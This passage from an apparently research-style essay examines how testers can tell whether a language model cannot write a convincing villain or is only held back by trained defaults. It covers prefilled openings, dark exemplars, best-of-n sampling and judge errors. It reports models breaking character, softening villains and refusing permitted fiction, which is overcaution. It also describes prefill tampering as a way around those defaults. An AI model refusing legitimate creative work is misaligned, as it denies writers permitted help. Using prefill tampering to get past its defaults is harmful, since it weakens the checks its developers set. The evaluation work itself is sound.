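If a tuned model has likewise planned a penitent courtier by the end of the prompt, a cunning first line will clash with that plan. The tester can reduce the clash by making the brief lead up to the line, for example by saying that the courtier begins by praising the physician. Higher entropy makes less likely continuations come up more often, and one of those could be a careless mention of the dose. Higher entropy isn't worse writing, though, and some novelists would welcome it. The study used simple prompts and models well behind the current ones, so the effect may differ in size in a long scene by a newer model.

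### Reading a relapse

Suppose the courtier delivers the prefilled line, follows it with two smooth sentences, and then breaks down and confesses. The model may be unable to keep up a deception, or it may have returned to its trained default or reacted to an opening that does not fit its plan or style. In the last two cases, the model could still have the skill.

The wording of the relapse offers a clue to whether the model is unwilling or unable to write the villain. Wang and colleagues found a soft turn such as "actually" or "on reflection" in 70% of the cases in which Opus 4.5 reverted after a prefilled opening. In one case, the prefill praised satin sheets, and the model finished the phrase before it wrote "Wait, you're asking about my preference, though." A courtier who suddenly says "But I must be honest with you, madam" resembles these reversions, while one who stays calm and lets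 slip that the poison was quick looks more like a failure of skill. However, about a quarter of the reversions had no such marker, and on the page these look the same as a lack of skill.

A better method is to give the same kind of opening to a second character who has as much to conceal as the courtier but means well. He could be a loyal friend who has discovered the murder and must hide it from the widow for her own safety. The tester writes him a line of the same length and style as the courtier's. If the friend keeps his secret over many drafts and the courtier keeps confessing, the most likely cause is a trained default against villains, since neither the inserted text nor trouble with secrets explains the difference very well. If both men reveal what they know, the model may lack the skill, or the inserted text may have disturbed both scenes.

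To tell those two apart, the tester can make the opening less foreign. Wang and colleagues gave the writer of the inserted text five of the target model's own answers to imitate. Opus 4.5 then detected 6% of the tampered reasoning and none of the other insertions. Reversion also fell, but by less. For the courtier, the simplest way to match the style is to use the opening of one of the model's own drafts, if any of them begins well. If the secrets still come out, foreign wording is probably not the cause. Even then, a single relapse is weak evidence until the tester can compare it with the results of other techniques.

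### Scoring the continuation

The most common mistake with prefills is to give the model credit for the tester's words. Take a 300-word scene in which the tester wrote the first 60 words. If a judge would rate the tester's part 8 out of 10 and the model's part 4, the average weighted by length is

(60 × 8 + 240 × 4) / 300 = 4.8

If the model's unaided scene also earned a 4, the prefill appears to have improved the writing by 0.8, even though the model wrote no better than before. The judge should read the opening for context and score only what follows it. For a fair comparison, that score should be set against the score for a passage of the same length from an unaided draft, starting equally far into the scene.

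Varying the length of the prefill shows how much of it the model needs. The tester can prefill the same scene with the name tag, the stage direction, the full line and finally a whole speech, and collect the same number of drafts for each. If the tag alone brings most of the improvement, the usual opening was the main obstacle and the model could already write the rest. If the drafts improve only with a whole speech, the model may be copying a manner it could not have produced alone, as it might copy an exemplar. An improvement that grows steadily with length is harder to interpret, because the tester is also writing more of the scene.

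The tester should also measure how soon the courtier stops sounding like a villain, for example by scoring each of his speeches separately and counting the drafts in which he is still composed and keeping his secret. If 36 out of 40 drafts pass at his first speech after the prefill, 30 at the second, 19 at the third and 8 at the fourth, more than half have failed by the third speech. If a longer prefill moves that point back to the sixth speech, the opening was keeping him in character. If the drafts fail at the same moment however long the prefill is, perhaps when the widow asks who sat with her husband on the last night, something in the story is causing the trouble. The tester can start a new prefill just after her question and see whether the courtier recovers.

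The prompt should not mention the prefill. When Wang and colleagues warned Opus 4.5 that someone might have inserted text into its replies, its resistance rose by 17 to 45 percentage points. A tester who adds a similar warning, or asks the model to confirm that the opening sounds right, may cause the relapse the test was meant to measure.

### Which models still accept a prefill

Anthropic used to recommend prefilling but has removed it from its newer models. Laravel News' *Claude Opus 4.6 adds adaptive thinking, 128K output, compaction API, and more* listed the removal among that model's breaking changes. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide*, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 return an error if a request ends with a prefilled reply, while Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and older models accept one. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* gives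 the same restriction for both of those models and for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Haiku 5.5 rejects prefills even with thinking turned off, according to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide*, whereas Haiku 4.5 accepts them only with thinking turned off.

To have the model continue a text, Anthropic now suggests quoting it in the user's message and asking the model to carry on from where it ends. This tests the courtier differently from a prefill. The model writes its reply from the first token, so it can again refuse, add a warning or restart the scene. Because the quoted line is in the user's message, it also works more like an instruction or a sample than the start of a reply. If the courtier is still weak with this method, a true prefill might have produced a better one.

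Outsiders therefore cannot run the real test on the newest Claude models. They can still run it on open-weight models, because anyone who runs a model on their own machine controls the text it continues. When a company hosts the model, the tester first has to check that it will continue a supplied opening. Wang and colleagues gave 75 combinations of model and provider an unfinished sentence to complete, and only 23 continued it properly in all three trials. Those that failed typically started again with a new greeting or repeated the opening. A tester who missed this could easily mistake a technical fault for an unwilling model.

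Haiku 4.5 is a good candidate among the Claude models that still accept prefills, because it so often broke character as the undead king Malachar. Researchers could rerun Ghate and colleagues' game with thinking off, once as before and once with each reply prefilled with only the king's name. The name contains no menace, so if the breaks became much rarer, most of them must have depended on how the reply began.

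## Few-shot exemplars: showing the model dark prose

Exemplars go in the user's message, so a tester can use them even with chat models that reject a prefilled opening. The tester pastes in a few passages of dark fiction, adds the brief about the courtier and the widow, and asks for the scene. If the courtier becomes a more convincing villain, the tester still has to work out how the passages helped.

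### How examples change what a model writes

Like a prefill, a sample passage influences everything the model writes after it. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, compare one use of examples to Bayesian reasoning. The model starts with some expectation about the kind of text that belongs here, and each example shifts it. In an idealised version with only two kinds of courtier, cunning and gentle, the odds of a cunning one after k examples are

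odds after = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₖ

where each L is the likelihood ratio of one example, meaning how many times more probable that example is if the prompt calls for a cunning courtier than if it calls for a gentle one.

Suppose a model's odds of writing a cunning courtier start at 1 to 99, and each passage has a likelihood ratio of 3. Five passages multiply the odds by 243, so about 71% of the drafts will have a cunning courtier. A model that starts at 1 to 9,999 reaches only 2.4% with the same five passages. This second model may write cunning men just as well as the first, but its training has left it with a much stronger default against doing so. Real models follow this arithmetic only roughly, and the fifth passage by one author usually adds less than the first.

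### Four things an exemplar can supply

A dark passage in the prompt can help in several ways at once:

- Permission. The passage shows that the user wants dark fiction, which may be all that a cautious model lacks.
- Format. It shows how long the scene should be, how much of it is dialogue, and that it ends without a moral.
- Style. It shows how the prose works, such as how a threat can sit inside a courtesy.
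- Content. It contains tricks, images and whole sentences that the model can reuse.

Giving the model permission hardly helps it, because permission contains nothing it could put in the scene. The most serious kind of help is supplying content, which the model may simply be copying.

The format of the examples can matter more than testers expect. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) tested worked examples in mathematics and found that strong models mostly used them for the layout of the answer and tended to ignore the reasoning. Fiction may differ, since a story has no single right answer for the model to reach without examples. But if a courtier stops lecturing the reader after the model has seen three scenes without a lecture, the model may have learned only where to end a scene.

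### Telling them apart in the courtier's scene

The tester can separate these effects by adding them one at a time, with the same brief and the same number of drafts for each prompt:

| Prompt | Permission | Format | Style | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief alone | No | No | No | No |
| Brief and stated permission | Yes | No | No | No |
| The same, with good passages that aren't dark | Yes | Yes | Literary | Little |
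| The same, with dark passages about unrelated plots | Yes | Yes | Literary and dark | Some tactics |

The permission should be a plain statement, for instance that the novel is for adults and the courtier may be as cruel and deceitful as the story needs. It shouldn't include guidance on how to write him, because that would be a style instruction.

If the passages that aren't dark are all sunsets and weddings, they will differ from the dark ones in more than darkness. A scene in which someone hides something out of kindness is a better choice. For example, a woman who has sold her piano to pay her brother's debts could tell him that she had tired of playing. This shows how to write a line with two meanings, without a villain. The dark passages could then show a bailiff talking a farmer out of his land, or a tutor turning a boy against his father. They should match the others in length and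 quality, and contain no poison, widows or physicians. Repeating the test with a second set of each kind would help rule out differences caused by one set being better written.

Suppose a judge accepts 2 of 40 drafts written from the brief alone. If stated permission raises that to 20, the model was holding back an ability it already had, because one sentence of permission can't teach it to write a poisoner. If the number stays low until the model sees the passage about the woman with the piano, the model needed a cue to write with subtext, and the villainy wasn't the obstacle. If the number jumps only with the dark passages, the result is ambiguous. The model may have needed stronger evidence than a statement that dark writing was welcome, or it may have borrowed the bailiff's methods from those passages.

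To help decide whether a draft copies the exemplars, the tester can use software to list every run of five or more words that the two share, but short matches prove little by themselves. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, notes that researchers who test whether a model has memorised a text usually require a match of about 37 words, because a phrase like "two cups on the table" can recur by chance. That threshold is too lenient here, because giving the courtier even one memorable eight-word sentence from the bailiff is too much copying. The tester can instead compare the drafts with both the passages in the prompt and, as a control, similar passages left out of it. If the drafts share three runs on average with each group, the overlap is ordinary English, but if they share nine with the passages in the prompt and three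 with the others, the model is copying.

Phrase matching will miss a tactic that the model borrows from an exemplar and rewords. If the bailiff offers to "spare" the farmer the paperwork and the courtier offers to spare the widow the physician's report, the two passages may share no phrase. Someone has to list the tactics in the exemplars and mark which ones appear in the drafts.

### Exemplars against fine-tuning on an author's books

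The most thorough comparison of exemplars with a stronger intervention concerns literary style rather than villains. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compares three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes. The task was to write a passage of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 admired authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie, Margaret Atwood and Cormac McCarthy.

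The writers and the models received the same prompt for each author. It contained 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style, and a detailed account of what happens in a real passage by that author. They had to write their own version of that passage. Five doctoral students in English literature helped prepare the prompts. Three writers imitated each author, for $75 a passage and with no time limit.

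Readers then compared a human passage with an AI passage without knowing which was which. They chose the better written passage or, when shown the author's original, the one closer to it in style. The readers were the 28 writers, who served as experts and never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public.

For the second half of the study, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the books of each of 30 living authors. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) describes the method, called instruction back-translation. The researchers cut the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each, and trained the model to turn each description back into the author's text. They left out of the training data the passage that the model would later have to imitate. The comparison with exemplars used 150 pairs of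 passages, and the comparison with fine-tuning used 90.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the choices as odds ratios. If p is the probability that a reader picks the AI passage, the ratio divides the odds of picking it by the odds of picking the human one:

OR = [p/(1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p)/p] = [p/(1 − p)]²

A value of 1 means no preference. Squaring makes the ratios look more extreme than the underlying shares, which the table gives in brackets.

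| Readers and question | AI with exemplars | AI after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Experts, quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers, style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

The experts clearly preferred the human passages when the models worked from exemplars, but they preferred the AI passages after fine-tuning. Part of this change could arise because the exemplar results cover three models and the fine-tuning results cover only one, but the change also appears in GPT-4o's results alone. According to Chakrabarty and Dhillon, the experts preferred GPT-4o's passages in 12% of comparisons when it worked from exemplars and in about 60% after fine-tuning.

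A tester who had stopped at the exemplars might have wrongly concluded that GPT-4o couldn't write literary prose to this standard, when training on a few books could get it there. The prompt included 20 excerpts, a style guide and a full outline, so a failure with three pasted paragraphs is even weaker evidence of a model's limits. The study doesn't show that exemplars are useless, though, because no model wrote without them for comparison.

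The fine-tuned model had some extra help. When a draft left out part of the outline or repeated the original author's words, the researchers generated another. They had GPT-4o correct grammar and logical slips in the fine-tuned drafts. A villain test should count these repairs as help, because a logical slip in the courtier's scene may be what gives him away.

The two groups of readers disagreed most about the passages written from exemplars, and the general readers hardly agreed even with one another. In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's analysis, the general readers tended to reward clear, easy-to-follow prose, while the experts looked at voice and at what the characters leave unsaid. One general reader complained about the endless sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for them. The disagreement matters for choosing a judge, because a reader with those tastes might well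 prefer a courtier who says what he means.

A few of the passages had dark subjects. The outline for the George Saunders imitation described a man who has assassinated one premier and is thinking of killing the next. The fine-tuned GPT-4o put him in a car in his dead uncle's garage, "eating Lorna Doones and listening to traffic reports" while he justifies the new murder to God. Expert readers preferred this to a human version, and one of them singled out the biscuits and the appeal to God for what they reveal about him. This is encouraging for anyone who wants better villains, but the outline had already supplied the man's crimes and reasoning. He also deceives only himself, while the courtier has to deceive someone else in the room.

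### Did fine-tuning teach the model or reveal what it could do?

Fine-tuning changes the model, so its success doesn't show whether the model already had the ability. On average, fine-tuning used 583 times as many tokens as the prompts with exemplars, which gave it plenty of opportunity to teach the model something new.

One result suggests that fine-tuning reveals an ability the model already has. The improvement over exemplars had almost no correlation with the amount of an author's work in the training set, which ranged from two books for Tony Tulathimutte to 22 for Haruki Murakami. If the model were learning each style from scratch, more books should help. But two books may already be enough to learn from. The researchers also trained on the books of Murakami and three other authors only once, and on everyone else's three times, which would have narrowed any advantage of a large collection.

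Fine-tuning can uncover text that a model has stored. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained models on Murakami's novels and got long verbatim stretches of books by other authors, which the models must have absorbed earlier. Cooper disputes their claim that this recovered up to 85–90% of some books, because the figure counts matches of only five words, but accepts that the longest stretches are genuine. These results show that models can recite stored text, but not that they can invent a poisoner's conversation.

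A tester could borrow the method of training a model on one thing and testing it on another. If a model trained on novels without deceivers then writes a much better deceitful courtier, the training can't have taught the deceit directly. But it could have taught subtext, restraint and other skills needed to write the courtier, so the result wouldn't fully prove that the model already had the ability.

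### Do tuned models follow examples less closely?

Exemplars may also have helped little because post-training makes models worse at following them. A model could then have the skill to write a convincing villain, see a good example, and still write the penitent courtier.

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish capability elicitation from in-context steerability. In capability elicitation, examples bring out knowledge or a skill on a task with a clear answer. In-context steerability is the ability to use new information in the prompt to override a default, for instance to write an email in a particular person's style. Dark exemplars call for both, but a model with a strong habit of writing gentle characters especially needs steerability.

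The researchers compared base and tuned versions of three fairly small models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, by giving each model examples from one person or source and testing how well it predicted the next item. On tasks with a fixed set of answers, the tuned version was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. On free text, it gave the real next item a lower probability in 117 of 144 comparisons and a higher one in 2. On ordinary ability tests with examples, the tuned versions did about as well as the base versions or better, with higher accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lower accuracy in 2.

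The losses in accuracy could be small. Llama's accuracy fell from 41.6% to 39.4% when predicting one person's survey answers from their other answers. The free-text result looks far worse, but some of it probably reflects overconfidence, since a tuned model concentrates its probability on a few continuations and scores very badly when a person writes something else. Sorensen and colleagues leave the cause open. They suggest that tuning may create defaults too strong for examples to override, as with the model that started at 1 to 9,999, or that it may train models too hard on tasks with one right answer.

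In another of their experiments, examples helped base models much more than tuned ones. The models produced 100 answers to each of 22 tasks with many valid answers. Given only a description, the base models averaged 5.8 different valid answers and the tuned models 11.7. With three examples added, the base models rose to 44.2 and the tuned models only to 20.7. The tasks measured variety, not literary merit, but the results are a reason to try the same dark exemplars on a base model where one is available. If the base version writes a cunning courtier from them and the tuned version doesn't, post-training has probably suppressed an ability or made it harder to reach with examples.

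Research on style gives some support to that plan. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that a base version of Llama 3.1 matched human writing most closely overall. In one comparison of a base model with its tuned version, tuning made the fiction more skewed.

Tuned models struggle to imitate a stranger's style from samples, even when the content is harmless. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) gave six models five samples of an ordinary writer's work and a summary of a new text to write in the same style. The summary fixed the content so that the evaluation could focus on style. Across more than 400 writers of emails, news, blogs and forum posts, the models often wrote in a generic tone, especially in the informal genres, and adding more samples helped little. Newer models may have the same problem. *How Well Can Large Language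 Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) found that the reviews written by each of six models, including GPT 5.2 and DeepSeek 3.2, still formed a separate cluster. If a model still writes a bland villain after seeing five dark passages, the cause may therefore be a general weakness at imitation rather than a reluctance to write villains.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, come closest to directly testing whether a model won't do something or can't, although they steered models with written instructions rather than exemplars. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism, in multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. The models soon chose the trained side by default. With further training, they also became worse at taking the other side when the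 prompt told them to.

The researchers then asked the models which of two answers expressed the requested view. They counted a failure as "won't" if the model could identify the answer but wouldn't give it, and as "can't" if it could do neither. Most were "can't" failures. But in Llama, a little further training on the identification task alone raised the model's success at both identifying and giving the requested answer from near zero to over 90% on new questions, while it mostly kept its trained default. The two tasks had similar wording, which may explain part of the recovery. Some models that no longer picked the opposing answer from a list could still argue for it in their own words, at least until training went further.

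This training was deliberately one-sided, and choosing between two answers is much simpler than writing a scene. But a tester can adapt the identification task to the courtier by showing the model two short versions of the visit, one sly and one penitent, and asking which man is deceiving the widow. A model that answers correctly may still be unable to write the sly version, since most readers can spot a good liar in a novel without being able to write one. If it can't tell the two apart, it probably can't make much use of dark exemplars either. Even then, a small amount of training might restore the ability, as it did for Llama, whose failures also looked like inability.

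## Best-of-n sampling: looking for a rare good villain among many drafts

In best-of-n sampling, the tester sends the same brief n times, and a judge (a person or another model) picks the best draft. Unlike prefills and exemplars, this method adds none of the tester's own prose, so the model wrote every word of the winning draft and can't have copied the courtier's manner from the tester.

Choosing the best draft still helps the model, but only by a limited amount. If the model writes a particular draft with probability q on each attempt, the probability that it appears among n attempts is at most nq, so picking the best of 100 can make any given scene at most 100 times as likely. Prefills and exemplars have no such limit. The best-of-n limit holds only if the tester does nothing beyond choosing among the drafts. A tester who reads twenty weak drafts, sharpens the brief and tries again is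 adding more help, as is one who splices together the best lines of three drafts.

### The chance of finding one good draft

Let p be the probability that a single draft contains a convincing courtier. Each draft fails with probability 1 − p, so if the drafts are independent, all n fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of getting at least one good draft is everything else:

P(at least one good draft) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

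Suppose p is 1%. Since 0.99¹⁶ is about 0.85, a tester who stops at 16 drafts has only a 15% chance of getting a good courtier. The chance rises to 63% with 100 drafts and 95% with 300.

If all n drafts fail, the tester can still estimate an upper limit on p, the chance that a single draft succeeds. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of n failures in a row, equal to 0.05 gives a limit of about 3/n when p is small, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 40 failures, p is probably below 7.5%, and after 300 it is probably below 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to safety tests. To rule out a 1% rate of harmful answers with less than a 5% risk of error, a tester needs 299 harmless answers in a row.

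No number of failures shows that p, the chance that a draft succeeds, is zero. A model that writes a good courtier once in a thousand drafts has a 74% chance of failing 300 times in a row.

### Drafts that are nearly the same

Many of the drafts may be nearly identical, with the courtier arriving at dusk, taking the widow's hand and weeping in 90 of 100. The formula still holds, because the model generates each draft independently and p already reflects its tendencies with that brief. But the tester usually wants to know about the model in general, and p might be very different if the brief were worded differently. A hundred near-copies therefore count as far fewer than a hundred tests of the model.

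Survey statisticians handle this with an effective sample size. If the tester collects n drafts in total, with m drafts from each wording, then

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where ρ measures how alike the scores of drafts from the same wording are. At ρ = 0 every draft counts in full, and at ρ = 1 all the drafts from one wording count as a single draft. Take ρ = 0.1. Then 300 drafts from one wording are worth about 10 independent ones, and if they all fail, the tester can rule out only success rates above roughly 27%. Ten drafts from each of 30 wordings are worth about 158, which brings the limit down to about 2%.

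Some evidence suggests that ρ can be high. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for unusual uses of a plastic bottle, with 10 prompts and 100 answers to each. Differences between prompts explained 36% of the variation in originality, and differences in how models responded to particular prompts explained another 12%. Differences among the same model's answers to the same prompt explained only 11%, and the choice of model explained the rest. For a single model, these figures make ρ about 0.82, so 100 answers to one prompt are worth little more than one.

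That is probably too pessimistic for the courtier. Some of the prompts were deliberately very different, including one that gave the model a creative persona, and each answer's score was an average over a list of ideas, which evens out luck. Still, a tester would do better to spread the drafts over several wordings of the brief than to draw them all from one. Each wording should give the same facts and no extra advice on being sly.

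### Why most of the judge's picks may be wrong

Reading 300 drafts of the same scene is tedious, so testers often have another model judge them. When good drafts are rare, even a fairly accurate judge can pass more bad drafts than good ones. Suppose p, the chance that a draft is good, is 1%, and the judge passes 80% of good drafts and 5% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 drafts, 10 are good, and the judge passes 8 of those. It also passes about 50 of the 990 bad ones, so only about 14% of the drafts it passes are good.

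A report that "the judge approved one of our 100 drafts" is therefore almost worthless as evidence that the model can write the courtier. This judge would approve at least one of 100 drafts 99.4% of the time if the model could not write the courtier at all, and 99.7% of the time if the model succeeded in 1% of drafts. Kaur makes the general point that, however often a test succeeds, it is informative only if its results differ between the two hypotheses.

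The simplest remedy is for a person to read the 58 drafts that passed instead of all 1,000. A second automatic judge with the same error rates would raise the share of good drafts from 14% to 72%, but only if the two judges' errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families classified how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and they shared so many errors that the panel was equivalent to about two independent judges. Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings by the same model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Neither task involved fiction, but a judge that mistakes shouting for cunning once will probably do so again.

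Drawing more drafts can make this worse. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, warns that a larger n makes it easier to find outputs that exploit a judge's errors. If the judge overrates menace, the highest-scoring of 300 drafts will tend to have the most menacing courtier rather than the most deceitful one.

### How well automatic judges choose between stories

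The most relevant experiment, in *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026), began with a benchmark of 1,133 premises, each with one preferred story and three inferior ones. Four language models did much of the initial ranking, and people checked it or ranked the stories themselves. Random guessing would pick the preferred story 25% of the time. GPT-4o, the best existing judge tested, picked it 66.3% of the time. Several reward models, which developers train to predict what people will like, did worse than guessing.

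The researchers then trained their own reward model, StoryReward, on about 100,000 pairs of stories. The better version scored 75.0% overall and 71.6% on stories that differed mainly in characterisation, the category closest to writing a villain.

For the best-of-n test, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises at temperature 1, which samples from the model's own probabilities without sharpening or flattening them. Two people independently ranked the 16 stories for each premise, and a senior annotator settled their disagreements. Each reward model then picked one story as the best, and in head-to-head comparisons the model whose pick stood higher in the human ranking won. StoryReward picked the lower-ranked story in fewer than 30% of comparisons. The rest include both wins and ties, where the two models picked the same story.

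This shows that training a judge on stories makes it better at choosing among one model's drafts. But the result only compares the judges with each other. It doesn't show how much better the chosen stories were than an average draft, or whether the best of 16 was any good. The premises were also general. If Llama writes a convincing poisoner in 1% of drafts, about 85% of batches of 16 will contain none, and even a perfect judge could only pick the least bad draft. StoryReward may also be biased. The stories its better version chose varied more in sentence length than the ones people preferred, and Xia and colleagues suspect that it treats this variation as a sign of quality.

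Other results are less encouraging about general-purpose judges. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts. Its scores correlated fairly well with the reference scores overall (0.47), but much of that correlation came from differences between prompts, because some prompts had better answers than others. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27. Picking the answer GPT-5 scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement over a random choice that a perfect judge would have achieved, partly because two thirds of the pairs had tied scores.

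Judges vary widely: on a smaller sample, GPT-5.2 captured 69% of the possible improvement and Llama 3.3 70B only 19%, so a newer model may judge the courtier much better than these figures suggest. GPT-5 captured 61% when asked which of two answers was better, up from 21% when it scored each separately, but this advantage disappeared in a stricter test that compared every pair among four answers. When one model wrote all the drafts, as it would for the courtier, Landesberg found only 2% of the possible improvement, though that pilot covered just 24 prompts.

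A particular danger with stories is that the judge gives many drafts the same score, which leaves the choice among them to chance. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) had an open-weight model rate 100 stories by people and 100 by five recent models. It gave every AI story 5 out of 5 for creativity, while human readers gave those stories an average of 3.27.

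Before relying on a judge, the tester should have people rank a few dozen drafts of the courtier's visit and check whether the judge agrees with them. Testing the judge on a good scene and an obviously broken one shows little about whether it can rank similar drafts. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers to the comparison, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling similar answers apart.

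### Do judges prefer predictable prose?

A cunning villain should sometimes surprise the reader, but models tend to write predictably. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, gave 28 models the beginnings of published short stories and compared the author's next sentence with the one each model wrote. The comparison used surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token. The human-written sentences typically had two to four times the surprisal of the model's own.

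Part of that gap is expected because a model assigns high probability to its own words. But on a second measure, designed to cancel this advantage, the story so far still helped less in predicting the author's sentence than the model's. Post-training usually widened the gap in surprisal. The ratio rose from 2.2 to 3.9 for Gemma 3 4B but hardly changed for Llama 3.1 8B. If good villains need this kind of surprise, they may be rare in a tuned model's drafts, and a small n will miss them. However, surprise correlated only weakly with quality, at about 0.1, and the quality scores came from another model.

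If post-training also made models prefer predictable prose, an automatic judge would throw out the drafts the tester was looking for. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this on two small open-weight families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, using versions saved at each stage of training. Each version wrote short stories and then judged pairs of stories by the other family. The post-trained versions wrote more predictably. Measured by a model from the other family, their stories were 7 to 9% less surprising per token than the base model's for OLMo-2, and 24 to 25% less for Zephyr.

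When the models judged which of two stories was better, training did not increase any version's preference for the more predictable one by even one percentage point in the main estimates. The data can't rule out a shift of about five points for the pairs that differed most. So a post-trained judge need not share a post-trained writer's habits, at least in these two families of seven-billion-parameter models.

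The judges' answers also depended on the wording of the question. As a basic check, each judge compared a story with the same words in random order. Both base models usually picked the real story as "more creative", but every trained version failed, and one chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. When asked which text was "better", all the judges passed. Even then, they were right only 50 to 70% of the time about whether a story had been written for a different prompt. That is a serious fault in a judge of villains, because a touching scene of honest condolence can be a good story and still ignore the brief. Narrower questions should help, such as whether the widow has any reason to distrust the courtier, and whether he mentions anything that only the poisoner could know.

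Raising the temperature can produce more surprising drafts because it makes unlikely words more common. When Nik Khah and Bahreini ran Zephyr at a temperature of 1.3, its stories became much less predictable, but some stopped making sense. In one, a river is missing from a map that has just shown it. The two researchers read four pairs of stories without knowing which was which and preferred the ordinary one every time. Four pairs are too few to settle the matter, but incoherence would hurt the courtier more than most characters because he has to keep his story consistent.

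### How often must a model succeed?

If the tester has dealt with all this and a person confirms one superb courtier in 1,000 drafts, the model can clearly produce such a text. Whether that makes it able to write villains depends on how reliably it must do so to count as able.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, propose thresholds for reasoning problems. They count a model as reliably able if it succeeds in at least one attempt in eight (12.5%), as incapable if it succeeds in less than about 2.3%, and its ability as transitional in between. The lower threshold comes from applying the rule of three to 128 attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) uses different thresholds. It calls problems "reachable" at success rates between 10 and 60%, and "boundary" cases below 10% if 256 attempts have more than a 40% chance of producing a success.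 It treats problems below that limit as out of reach, which corresponds to a success rate of about 0.2% or less.

| Good drafts | At least one in 16 | In 100 | In 300 | Wang, Li and colleagues | *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Able | Reachable |
| 5% | 56% | 99% | Nearly 100% | Transitional | Boundary |
| 1% | 15% | 63% | 95% | Incapable | Boundary |
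| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 26% | Incapable | Out of reach |

The two schemes classify a model that succeeds 1% of the time differently. Calling it incapable seems too harsh, since it has a 72% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts. But it would be just as odd to call it capable when a user would have to read about a hundred drafts to find one convincing villain. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* states that its cut-offs are not fundamental constants, and the same is true of any others. The tester should report the success rate itself and how many wordings of the brief it covers.

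A very large n also makes the test too easy to pass. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that as the number of attempts grows, the chance of at least one success increasingly reflects only whether the success rate is above zero, which it is for almost any text. The paper proposes choosing a reliability threshold first and then counting the tasks that meet it. A tester could write 50 briefs with different schemers and report how many yield a good scene in at least 10% of drafts.

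A low success rate can also hide skills that the model has. Wang, Li and colleagues consider problems in which several steps must all go right. If each of five steps succeeds 30% of the time, independently of the others, the whole succeeds 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of the time. Raising each step to 70% brings the whole to about 17%. In their experiments with invented algebra problems, models trained only on single steps became better at whole chains, and the product of the steps' success rates predicted success on the chain well. They regard the result as a new ability, although the models could already do each step.

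The courtier's visit has such steps, including persuading the widow to refuse an examination of the body. A tester can check for this by choosing the best of five drafts at each step and having the model continue from the winner. If each of five steps succeeds in 30% of drafts and the judge is perfect, this method produces a complete scene 40% of the time, while 25 whole drafts would contain a good one only 6% of the time. But more of the success then comes from the tester's help, because the tester makes five choices instead of one, and together they can make a given scene over 3,000 times as likely.

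The failed drafts are also informative. Suppose 6 drafts out of 1,000 are good, and in 990 of the others the courtier never tries to deceive anyone, because he repents at the door or the model has written a scene of honest comfort. He attempts the deception in only 10 drafts and succeeds in 6. Harding and Sharadin would judge the model on those 10 alone. Ten attempts are too few for a precise rate, but this looks like a suppressed ability. If he instead attempts the deception in 700 drafts and still succeeds in only 6, the overall rate is the same 0.6%, but nearly every attempt fails, which points to a lack of skill.

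## Contrastive decoding: strengthening the dark parts of a character profile

Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the model's probabilities, so it can find a cunning courtier only if the model sometimes writes one. Contrastive decoding changes the probabilities at every word, favouring words that the dark parts of a character's profile make more likely. Jun and colleagues developed a version for immoral characters. They argue that post-training suppresses such characters, based partly on what the method recovered and partly on earlier experiments about why models play them badly.

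### The characters and the tests

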